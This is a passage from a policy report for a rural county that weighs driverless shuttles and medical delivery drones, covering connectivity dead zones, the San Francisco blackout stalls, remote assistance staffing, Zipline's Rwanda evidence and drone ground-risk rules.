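A paid driver could fill that gap by bringing riders from their farms to the start of the pavement, where a driverless car would pick them up. Driving two miles of gravel each way takes about 12 minutes at 20 mph, while driving a rider to the clinic and returning takes nearly an hour. Allowing for the distance between farms, one driver might serve two or three times as many people this way. The transfer would be hard on some riders, especially wheelchair users in January.

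A lower speed limit for the van is a milder restriction. It makes sense on loose gravel, where a van needs more distance to stop. On the highway it would create a new danger, because drivers doing 55 mph would try to overtake the slow van.

The restriction also has to hold when conditions change. With ice on its lidar, the Iowa shuttle could not have detected that it had left its operational design domain (ODD). Until the company shows that its cars detect such faults, the county should rely on an external rule, such as stopping the service whenever the road department issues an ice warning. The county still needs a plan for cars that are mid-trip when rain starts to freeze.

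A narrow operational design domain (ODD) can become permanent by default, because the cars gather no evidence about the conditions it excludes. The county can prevent this by having a safety driver take the cars out without passengers on gravel and in snow, while the public service runs elsewhere.

### Choosing a remedy and testing the result

Before paying for any of this, the company should look for a simple error. The Iowa team halved one cause of disengagements by correcting speed limits in the map, and the German-trained car detector recovered much of its accuracy after researchers corrected its assumptions about car size. For the problems that remain, the best remedy depends on their cause:

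| Problem | First remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting oncoming vehicles on gravel | Local recordings | The right response depends on local custom |
| Unfamiliar junctions on paved roads | Practice on the local map | The layout is new but the driving is ordinary |
| Farm machinery and livestock | Recordings from many farming areas | One county may supply too few examples |
| Snow and ice | Narrower ODD for the first winter | The company needs a winter to collect data |
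| Fast traffic beyond sensor range | Narrower ODD until the sensors improve | Training cannot extend a sensor's range |

Every remedy except a narrower ODD produces software that differs from the version with the safety record. Training can improve one skill and damage another, as with the planner that strayed less on recorded scenes after further training but drove worse in simulation. Suppose 1,000 clinic trips include 400 meetings with oncoming vehicles on gravel and 14,000 miles of highway. New training reduces the car's failures in those meetings from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, or from 4 to 0.4. But it raises highway failures from one every 10,000 miles to one every 2,500, or from 1.4 to 5.6. The total rises from 5.4 to 6, and the added failures happen at higher speed. A test on gravel alone would not detect them.

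Engineers can't rule out such damage by inspecting the software. In Shirouzu's *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but says it is difficult to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects systems of this kind to be faster to develop and deploy, but would not call them safer than the alternatives. Waymo told Shirouzu that end-to-end models, which go straight from sensor data to driving decisions, are not enough to guarantee safety at scale.

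The county should therefore ask for new validation of the exact version it will receive. The company should repeat its old tests to check whether anything got worse, and run new ones on local roads that it used neither for training nor for choosing between versions. If it tries twenty versions in the same valley and keeps the best, that version's result will be partly luck. NOMAD likewise presents its results as a way to adapt software cheaply, not as proof that the software is ready for the road. Supervised local driving comes after these tests, and the distance needed depends on how rare the failures are.

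Narrowing the ODD doesn't change the driving software, so the earlier evidence still applies to the conditions that remain. The county needs to test the new boundary, which it can do by sending a car towards a closed gravel road, or simulating an ice warning halfway through a trip, and checking that the car turns back or stops somewhere safe.

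## Checking what happens when the network or the power fails

A car that handles the county's roads well may still need a mobile signal and a charged battery to finish its trips. The valleys have no coverage even on an ordinary day, and an ice storm can knock out the power and the phone masts together. A drone can also lose its control link, and a clinic's connection can be too slow for its software, but a car that loses its connection may stop in traffic.

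### What a driverless car needs a connection for

| Use of the link | Can the car drive without it? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Yes, until it meets something it can't resolve | About 200 miles on average |
| Position corrections | Only if it can also locate itself with lidar or cameras | From seconds to a whole trip |
| Map updates and road closures | Yes, with an outdated map | Until a road changes |
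| Software updates | Yes | Weeks, unless the update fixes a danger |
| Orders to leave an emergency area | Yes, but it may drive into the area | No safe gap during an emergency |
| Calls to rider support or an ambulance | Yes | No safe gap after a crash |

The 200-mile figure comes from Waymo's cars in California, which stopped for assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The other entries are rough judgements, and the county should ask the company for its own figures.

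Suppose the 3 miles of the clinic trip without a position correction also have no mobile signal, which is likely if the corrections arrive over the mobile network. Ten cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would cover 75,000 miles a year in that dead zone. At Waymo's city rate, they would stop there and request assistance about 370 times a year, or about once a day, but no request would get through. Some would resume driving without help, but others would wait.

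Companies say that an unanswered request from a vehicle should not be dangerous. Aurora (2026), in one of seven letters from self-driving companies to US Senator Edward Markey, wrote that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it got no answer. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars are designed to alert staff within about a tenth of a second of a collision, and to pull over whether or not staff confirm it. A crash in a dead zone is harder to deal with, because the car could still pull over but the alert would not get out.

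### Advising a car and driving it

Remote driving needs a much better connection than remote assistance. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on those letters and follow-up questions, gives the delays that the companies were willing to disclose:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
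| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |

With Motional's delays, a picture would take 300 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and a command 80 milliseconds to return. In those 380 milliseconds, a car travels over 9 m at 55 mph and 1.7 m at 10 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent limit for remote assistance in research or federal standards.

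Five of the companies, including Motional, say their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla says in its letter that its staff can take control as a last resort, once the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

A remote assistant's advice can arrive late without causing harm if the car checks it against what its sensors detect, but that check can fail. The senator's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. Whether a delay contributed is unknown.

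The amount of data matters as well as the delay. Four photographs of 200 kilobytes each would take about six seconds to reach a remote assistant over a weak connection of 1 megabit a second, which is tolerable if the car has already stopped somewhere safe. Four live video streams, at an assumed 3 megabits a second each, would need a continuous 12 megabits a second. A valley with one bar of signal might therefore support remote advice but not remote driving, so the county should measure upload speed as well as coverage.

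### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented failure happened in San Francisco, a city with good networks. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire contributed to a blackout that affected 130,000 homes and businesses there, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., the company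 began calling some back because its own facilities had lost power.

At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

During those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

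*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

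Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most of the incident reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already in the street.

The city thinks there were more incidents than it recorded, because staff were too busy to log them all. It also warns that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the blackout.

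#### Why the cars stopped

At first, several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames a backlog of requests. Its explanation fits the events fairly well, because the cars had handled dark signals for hours before the requests piled up, and the hotline was overwhelmed too. Lost connections may still have delayed some cars, but the city cannot check because Waymo keeps the detailed records of the stops confidential.

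Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's explanation is similar. The company says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small and is now adapting them to its present size.

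Waymo and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, disagree over whether the company should have expected the problem. Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", but Cummings told Axios that "California loses power all the time". An earlier incident supports her view. On June 8, 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called the same hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that its hotline could fail in an emergency, even if it had never faced a blackout this large.

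#### What changed afterwards

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in these requests also alerts its staff. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, the company apologized and described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote assistant supports, or when it would have more staff.

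California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency area, direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A rural county outside California would have to write such terms into its own agreement.

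Neither state regulator seems to have published a finding on the cause of the stoppages. San Francisco asked the utilities commission to make disaster planning an early priority, but a proposed decision from September, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), has headings for permits, exemptions, airports and similar matters, and none for the blackout. The department banned Waymo's driverless freeway trips in November 2026 for a different reason. The ban followed repeated incursions into construction zones, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

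The changes may work well for dark traffic lights, but other emergencies can still stop the cars. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The county should ask for a limit that applies whatever the cause, such as suspending the service whenever a certain share of cars is waiting for help.

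### How many people it takes to answer

A fleet's need for remote staff depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes:

staff busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request / 60

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. If each car needs a person's help once every two hours, for one minute each time, about 8 people are busy at any moment. If a blackout makes each car need help every ten minutes, for two minutes each time, 200 people are busy. The work grows 24-fold because the cars need help 12 times as often and for twice as long.

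Suppose the company has 30 people on duty, nearly four times what it normally needs. They can answer 15 requests a minute, so helping all 1,000 cars once takes about 67 minutes. In that time, each car drives for eight minutes, gets help for two and waits for the other 57. At any moment, about 850 cars are stopped in the queue. More than half the fleet would be waiting within about ten minutes of the change, which supports Koopman's view that a company should suspend service at the first signs of trouble, a step that took Waymo about 55 minutes.

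Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At the hypothetical rate of requests during a blackout, the 829 cars in San Francisco alone would have kept 166 people busy. The true rate is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars request help. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers, so it may need fewer people than this calculation suggests.

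Ten cars in the county would add very little work. They need five minutes of help an hour at the normal rate, and would keep two people busy at the higher rate in an ice storm. But the same staff probably also serve the company's cities, so a blackout in San Francisco could leave a car in the county waiting for help even on a clear, dry day. The county should ask the company to reserve staff for it, or to give priority to any car stopped on a fast road. It should also ask what happens when a whole operations centre fails. Waymo has four centres and says it automatically moves work from one to another.

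### Where a car may stop

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began to stall across Wuhan, China, many of them in the middle of the road. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a police officer's estimate that at least 100 vehicles were affected. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes a passenger who got stuck on an elevated ring road and whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

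Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars. A message in the passenger's car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a lost connection to the company's systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had not confirmed this when Wang's article appeared. China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

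The California DMV's January 2026 draft rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), define a minimal risk condition but do not specify where the car should stop or how much risk may remain. Even a stop in a traffic lane may therefore meet the definition.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum level of safety that every such stop must meet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he connects this to the levels of automation. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice is properly Level 4. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably Level 3, which requires a person ready to take over, and a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat.

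The county's highway is a strong reason for a minimum standard. A car could stop there at night in an unlit 55 mph lane, out of mobile coverage. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react. Including that time, an approaching driver needs about 150 m to stop with ordinary firm braking. If a crest hides the car until the driver is 120 m away, the driver hits it at about 32 mph, unless they brake harder or steer around it. On a quiet night with 30 vehicles an hour in that lane, the passenger would face this risk 30 times during an hour's wait for a recovery truck.

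Stopping in a live lane is justified only when the car cannot move safely. A car with failing brakes, or with ice across its lidar, may be safer standing in its lane than searching for somewhere better, and a narrow bridge may have no safe place to stop. The county could require a car that can still steer, brake and detect the road edge to continue slowly, with its hazard lights on, to the next farm entrance or lay-by. The company would have to mark those places on a map stored in the car. It should also report every stop in a live lane as a failure, even if nobody hits the car.

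Losing the network signal does not by itself affect a vehicle's steering, brakes or sensors, so it is rarely a good reason to stop on a fast road.

### Getting through the dead zones

The companies' letters describe different responses to a lost connection. Nuro's vehicles come to a safe state if they lose connection completely. Motional also brings its vehicles to a safe state, partly so its staff can keep track of the fleet. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Zoox says its robotaxis can operate fully without a connection to remote staff.

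On the clinic trip, a car needs about three minutes to cross the gravel mile without signal at 20 mph, and just over two minutes to cross the two highway miles at 55 mph. A car that stops after a minute without signal would never complete the trip. The county should ask how many seconds a car will drive without a connection, and whether that changes with a passenger aboard.

Official coverage figures often count the people who live within reach of a signal, so a county where 95% of residents have coverage can still have a dead zone on every route to the clinic. In a poorer country, these figures may include networks that carry only calls and texts, which is enough to summon help but not to send pictures. The road department can get better figures by driving the service's routes with a phone from each carrier and recording upload speed and delay every few seconds. It should repeat the drive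 in summer, when leaves can weaken the signal.

Using several carriers is a fairly cheap improvement. If two carriers each miss 15% of a route and their gaps are unrelated, only about 2% of the route has no signal from either. But the same hill often blocks both, or both use the same mast, so the true figure could be close to 15%. A second carrier also helps little if a blackout takes out both networks. The county should ask each carrier how long its masts can run on batteries, and plan to suspend the cars well before the batteries run out.

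Satellite links can cover roads that no mast reaches, and links through low-orbit satellites are fast enough for remote assistance. They need a clear view of the sky, which steep valleys and trees can block. Little has been published on how well they work for driverless cars, so the company should test one on the county's worst road before relying on it.

Limiting the service to covered roads is simple when cars have a choice of route. In the clinic example they have no other route, so the county would have to pay for a new mast or let cars cross the gap unsupervised. Jiji Press reports that engineers in the Yokohama bus trial tested ways to predict connection quality along a bus's route and adjust base stations and frequencies in advance. A rural operator could use similar predictions to delay a trip when a mast is down, but adjusting base stations doesn't help where there is no mast.

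The cheapest safeguard is a timer, since the company knows when a car enters the dead zone and roughly when it should come out. If a car that needs three minutes to cross has not reappeared after six, staff can call the sheriff or a nearby volunteer without waiting for an alert. The car should also carry a satellite emergency beacon, or at least a sign showing passengers which way to walk for a signal.

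#### Japan's monitoring requirement

Japan requires operators to monitor Level 4 vehicles remotely, so a network connection is a condition of approval by a prefectural public safety commission. Waymo's remote assistants do not watch its cars continuously and respond only when a car requests help. Monitoring could catch problems that Waymo's approach misses, because a car with a faulty sensor may not detect that it needs help.

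But such a rule is hard to meet in the mountain villages that most need driverless buses. If the rule requires unbroken monitoring, a bus cannot legally pass through a valley without signal, even if it could do so safely. A small country that adopts a similar rule should state how long a gap in monitoring it allows and under what conditions, because a three-minute gap is much less risky at 12 km/h on an empty road than on a highway.

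### Cutting the connection on purpose

The county can test most of this before the service opens. With a safety driver aboard and the road closed, the company can switch off the car's connection on the gravel, on the highway and halfway through a left turn, and record where the car goes and how long it takes to leave the lane. The test should include a weak, intermittent signal, because a car that keeps reconnecting may never start its fallback.

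Power cuts need a separate test because the county's only depot could lose electricity, as Waymo's depots did during the San Francisco blackout. Each car should keep enough charge to finish its trip and return to the depot, with a margin for cold weather and detours. The depot gate should also open without mains power.

Koopman suggests that companies hold mock disaster drills and invite local officials. In the county, a drill could start with a dispatcher ringing the company's hotline at 3 a.m. to report a car blocking the only road to a farm where someone has collapsed. The ambulance in San Francisco was delayed by 40 minutes even though the city has many alternative streets. There may be no way round on a single-track road, so the fire crew should practise moving the car themselves, without a phone signal.

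## Judging drones over sparsely populated land

Gravel, ice and blocked lanes don't slow a delivery drone, and it carries no passengers. The people it could hurt are on the ground or in other aircraft, so the county can't judge it by the crash rates it used for cars. Medical drones also have better evidence of helping patients than any self-driving van does, and the best of that evidence comes from Rwanda.

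### Why medical drones started in the countryside

In 2016 Rwanda's government hired Zipline, an American drone company, to fly blood to hospitals that are slow to reach by mountain road. According to Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026), the 4-mile drive in Muhanga from Zipline's base to a large hospital takes 30 minutes, and the flight takes four minutes. The drone, a small fixed-wing aeroplane, takes off from a launcher, drops its package by parachute and flies back to base, so the hospital needs only a clear patch of ground.

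A robotaxi company needs many riders close together, but a drone with a range of 80 km can serve about 20,000 km² from one base. A single customer, the health ministry, pays for the network. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Saving Lives, One Drone at a Time*, Zipline's chief executive, Keller Rinaudo Cliffton, says the company wanted to start with a national health system to show what drone delivery could do on a large scale.

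Another common reason for starting in rural areas is that drones there fly over few people, but this hardly applies to Rwanda. Nearly 15 million people live on its roughly 26,000 km², or about 570 per km², which is denser than the Netherlands. A drone over rural Rwanda therefore passes above far more people than one over an American farming county.

Most figures for the current scale of Zipline's operations come from the company. Its country director, Pierre Kayitana, told Michigan Public that a drone leaves every 50 seconds on average, which would be about 630,000 flights a year if drones flew around the clock. Zipline has two bases in Rwanda and will soon open a third, paid for by an American grant. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* puts the company's total at over two million deliveries in six countries. Onukwue (2026), in *Zipline inks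 Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery*, describes a deal that would supply a third of the Ivorian population, and allAfrica (2026) reports plans for at least 20 more African bases within two years.

### What the flights did for patients

The gain in speed is well established. Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) studied 12,733 blood orders that drones delivered in Rwanda between March 2017 and December 2019. Orders took an average of 49.6 minutes, including packing, according to *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a review that summarizes their results. That was 79 or 98 minutes faster than by road, depending on how the researchers estimated the driving time. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports that the saving ranged from 3 to 211 minutes between facilities.

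Faster blood doesn't necessarily save lives, and the best test of whether it did is Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues' *Last-mile Delivery in Health Care*. They studied 39 public hospitals outside the capital, 29 of which began using drones at various times before July 2020. This allowed a comparison known as difference-in-differences:

effect = change at hospitals that had started − change at hospitals that had not

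Suppose the death rate among women who bleed heavily after childbirth falls from 4% to 1.5% at hospitals with drones, and from 4% to 3.5% at the others over the same months. Under this method, the drones' estimated effect is a reduction of 2 percentage points. The other half point is the fall expected without drones, from whatever improved everywhere, such as better midwifery.

In the real data, 3.56% of these women died before the drones came. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care* reports that the service cut deaths by 51% among these women and by 30% among trauma patients. The researchers found no clear change for HIV, respiratory infections or diarrhoea, where fast blood delivery should make little difference. That supports their conclusion, although the HIV and diarrhoea estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change. A maternity programme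 that reached the same hospitals in the same months could also have caused part of the fall in deaths from bleeding.

The percentages describe small numbers of deaths. Before the drones, a typical hospital lost about one woman a year to bleeding after childbirth. The estimated fall in these deaths, 0.05 per hospital per month, comes to about 17 lives a year across the 29 hospitals, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 31. The fall in trauma deaths, 0.24 per hospital per month, comes to about 84 lives a year, with a plausible range of 15 to 150. Most of the people saved were probably trauma patients, although the mothers get more press coverage.

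The benefit also depended on distance. In the quarter of hospitals with the shortest flights, the death rate from bleeding fell by 3 percentage points. In the quarter with the longest flights, it fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. A county choosing a site for a drone base should therefore measure the flight time to the hospital that treats bleeding patients, not just check that it is within range.

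Hospitals at every distance cut their stock of red blood cells, by 63% on average, and wasted 40% less. This saves scarce blood, but a hospital that used to keep about 19 units now keeps about 7, and will run out sooner if a storm grounds the drones. The county should set a minimum stock before its hospitals get used to fast deliveries.

University funds paid for this research, though one of its authors works for the health ministry that buys the service. The evidence from Ghana, where Zipline started in 2019, is less independent. *Delivering trust*, which Zipline wrote with the Ghana Health Service, reports 56.4% fewer maternal deaths at the facilities the company served in the Ashanti region. MyJoyOnline reports that the sample included 191 facilities, 99 of them served by Zipline.

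That comparison may be flawed. Referrals in the Ashanti study rose 3.4-fold, according to *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* (Adjei-Banuah, Ismaguel and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 papers on African medical drones. If the served facilities were sending more of their difficult cases to other hospitals, some of the deaths may have occurred there instead.

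Modelled benefits vary even more. Kremer, Haruna and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for Zipline, estimated that faster vaccine delivery in Ghana's Western North region could have saved about 727 lives. In a later model, also based on Ghanaian vaccine deliveries, the drones saved four children in the study districts in 2021. The two models cover different districts and diseases, but a ministry should check each model's assumptions before relying on it. Ospina-Fadul, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Aerial Logistics for Maternal and Newborn Health*, estimated a cost in Ashanti of about $107 per year of healthy life gained, which would be very good value. This estimate also comes from a simulation with Zipline staff among its authors.

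Ghana's government has become less enthusiastic. Rainbow Radio Online's *Ghana pays $528,000 monthly to Zipline under a take-or-pay contract* (2025) quotes the health minister as saying that the country pays $88,000 a month for each of six bases, however little it uses them. The minister cited an audit in which only 12% of the areas served were hard to reach and only 4% of deliveries were emergencies. In Rwanda, 40% of blood deliveries during the study period were emergencies, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because Ghana's service carries many goods besides blood. A routine vaccine delivery can also be worth making, but the price of a drone is hard to justify where a motorcycle could arrive the same afternoon.

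An opposition member of parliament said that three of the six bases would stop work on November 25, 2025, because the government owed 175 million cedis (Arthur-Mensah, 2025, *Three Zipline centres to halt operations over alleged government debt*). One of the three, Sefwi Wiawso, is in the region of the 2023 vaccine study. News Ghana's *Zipline Suspends Three Ghana Centres Over Unpaid Government Debt* reports that the company had begun to dismantle the three bases. Such a closure leaves a clinic that has given up its van and spare stock worse off than if it had never used drones.

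Drones also remove only one of the delays a patient faces. Michigan Public reported on a Rwandan woman, bleeding in late pregnancy, who travelled 50 minutes by motorbike to a clinic with no doctor, then two hours by ambulance to a hospital. A drone delivered blood to the hospital within minutes of the order. The blood saved her life, but it could not have helped her at the clinic.

### Working out the risk to people on the ground

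A falling drone is dangerous mainly where there is somebody to hit. The expected number of deaths is

deaths per flight hour = *f* × *A* × *D* × *k*

Here *f* is the number of crashes per flight hour, *A* is the area the drone strikes in km², *D* is the number of people per km², and *k* is the chance that a person it strikes dies. Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours and strikes 10 m², and half the people it strikes die. It would kill 2.5 people per billion flight hours over land with 5 people per km², and 2.5 per million flight hours over a city with 5,000 people per km².

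At 64 mph, the average speed of Zipline's drones in Rwanda, this comes to 0.004 deaths per 100 million miles over the sparse land and 3.9 over the city. With these invented values, the drone would be about 400 times safer per mile over the sparse land than driving on rural American roads, and nearly four times as deadly over the city as driving on urban ones.

The risk estimate has to use the population density under the route, because a county average can mislead. If 95% of a flight passes over land with 1 person per km² and 5% over a village with 500, the village accounts for 96% of the risk. A short detour around the village would remove nearly all of the risk. The risk also depends on whether people are indoors, where roofs protect them from a light drone, and on the time of day, since a school playground at noon is far more crowded than the census suggests.

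#### How regulators use density

Many regulators, including those in the EU, apply a version of this calculation called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote it. The operator first looks up a ground-risk class:

| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m wide, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people taking part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
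| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

These values are from version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024. Earlier versions used terms such as "sparsely populated", which were easier to dispute. Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one before. An operator can lower the class by showing, for example, that a parachute makes the impact much less harmful. If the class stays above 7, the drone needs certification, much as a passenger aircraft does.

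SORA then combines the ground class with a class for the risk of meeting other aircraft to assign one of six assurance levels, which determine how much proof the operator must provide. A 3 m drone in low rural airspace over 4 people per km² needs level II, which corresponds roughly to losing control once in 100 flight hours. Over a city with 4,000 people per km², it would need level V, which corresponds to roughly once in 100,000 hours. A drone approved for the countryside may therefore be a thousand times less reliable than one needed over a city.

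The operator must also consider the neighbouring land, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes or 5 km, whichever is greater. If there is a town just beyond an empty valley, the system that keeps the drone inside its permitted area may have to meet stricter requirements.

#### Why a clean record over empty land proves little

Suppose a company has flown a million hours over land with 5 people per km² and killed nobody. A drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours would have crashed about 100 times, with 0.0025 expected deaths. A drone that crashes once in 100 hours would have crashed about 10,000 times and still had a 78% chance of killing nobody. The second drone would kill about 250 people in a million hours over the city. The absence of deaths therefore gives the company almost no evidence about which drone it has.

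Rwanda's drone service is a somewhat better test because it is larger and flies over more crowded land. If its 630,000 flights a year last 40 minutes each, drones with the hypothetical crash rate would kill about one person every eight years. Several years without a death would therefore be unsurprising even at that crash rate.

A company wanting to move from the county to a city, or the reverse, should report every crash, forced landing, parachute opening and lost control link per flight hour, whether or not anybody was nearby. These events happen often enough to count, and they are evidence about the drone itself. Rates from one place are still an imperfect guide to the other, because tall buildings block satellite signals and make the wind gusty, while the countryside has hazards of its own.

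### What empty land makes harder

Some drones need a control link so that a person can redirect them, and hills can block that link. A drone at 400 feet usually has a better signal than a car in the valley below, but it may lose the signal when it descends behind a ridge to make a delivery. A fixed-wing drone can't hover until the link returns, and at 64 mph it covers more than 5 miles in five minutes. The county should ask for the exact route that each drone follows after losing its link, and check that route for villages and rising ground. It should also ask what happens if satellite positioning fails at the same time. GPS interference was among the problems in early trials in Madagascar, Malawi and Senegal, according to Adjei-Banuah and colleagues.

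Terrain is a problem even with a perfect signal. To stay below 400 feet over hills, a drone has to climb and descend with the ground, which uses energy and requires an accurate elevation map. These maps often leave out new radio masts and the thin power lines that cross valleys. Someone from the electricity company can probably find more of these obstacles in an afternoon than the drone company would from satellite images.

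#### Wind and rain without a local forecast

The nearest weather station may be at an airport 40 miles away, on the other side of the hills, so its readings may not match the wind on the drone's route. On a round trip, a tailwind one way doesn't make up for a headwind the other way, because the drone spends longer flying into the wind. Flying 40 miles out and 40 back at 64 mph takes 75 minutes in still air. With a steady 30 mph headwind on the way out, the outward leg takes 71 minutes and the return 26, for a total of 96. A battery sized for the still-air trip plus a 20% reserve would run out before the drone got home.

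In Malawi, wind brought a medical drone down into Lake Malawi. Rain was the main obstacle when drones carried 2,537 samples from suspected Covid-19 cases in Ghana, and the laboratory needed road transport as a backup. In December 2024, light rain led two of Amazon's delivery drones to crash at a test site in Oregon. Their lidar sensors measured their height incorrectly, and the software cut the motors. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon changed the software. Amazon is one of the world's richest companies and its drones still failed in light rain, so the county has good reason to ask for test flights in local drizzle.

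A few cheap weather stations along the route would help, and farmers may already have some. The operator should also report how many days a year the weather would ground the drones, and the clinic needs a driver for those days.

#### Crop-dusters and rescue helicopters

Over farmland, airliners stay far above delivery drones. The aircraft that fly as low as the drones are mostly crop-dusters and helicopters, including air ambulances that may land in any field. Some of these aircraft don't broadcast their position, so a drone that relies only on these broadcasts can't detect them.

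Pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast their position can't be expected to see a drone in time to avoid it. A crop-duster at 140 mph and a drone at 64 mph approach each other head-on at about 91 metres per second. American guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognize the danger and turn away. In that time, the two would close 1,140 m. At that distance, a drone with a 3 m wingspan looks about as wide as a 2 mm object held at arm's length. The drone therefore needs its own way to detect these aircraft, such as radar or microphones that pick up engine noise.

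SORA generally gives uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet over rural land a low air-risk class. That is reasonable on average over a year, but it may be too low for a valley during aerial spraying season. The county can ask spraying companies for their schedules and give the ambulance dispatcher a phone number to call to have the drones grounded at once.

Collisions are a real danger, although the best-known recent case involved a hobby drone. In January 2025, the drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing. The crew landed safely, but the plane was out of action while the fire was burning.

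#### Finding a drone after it crashes

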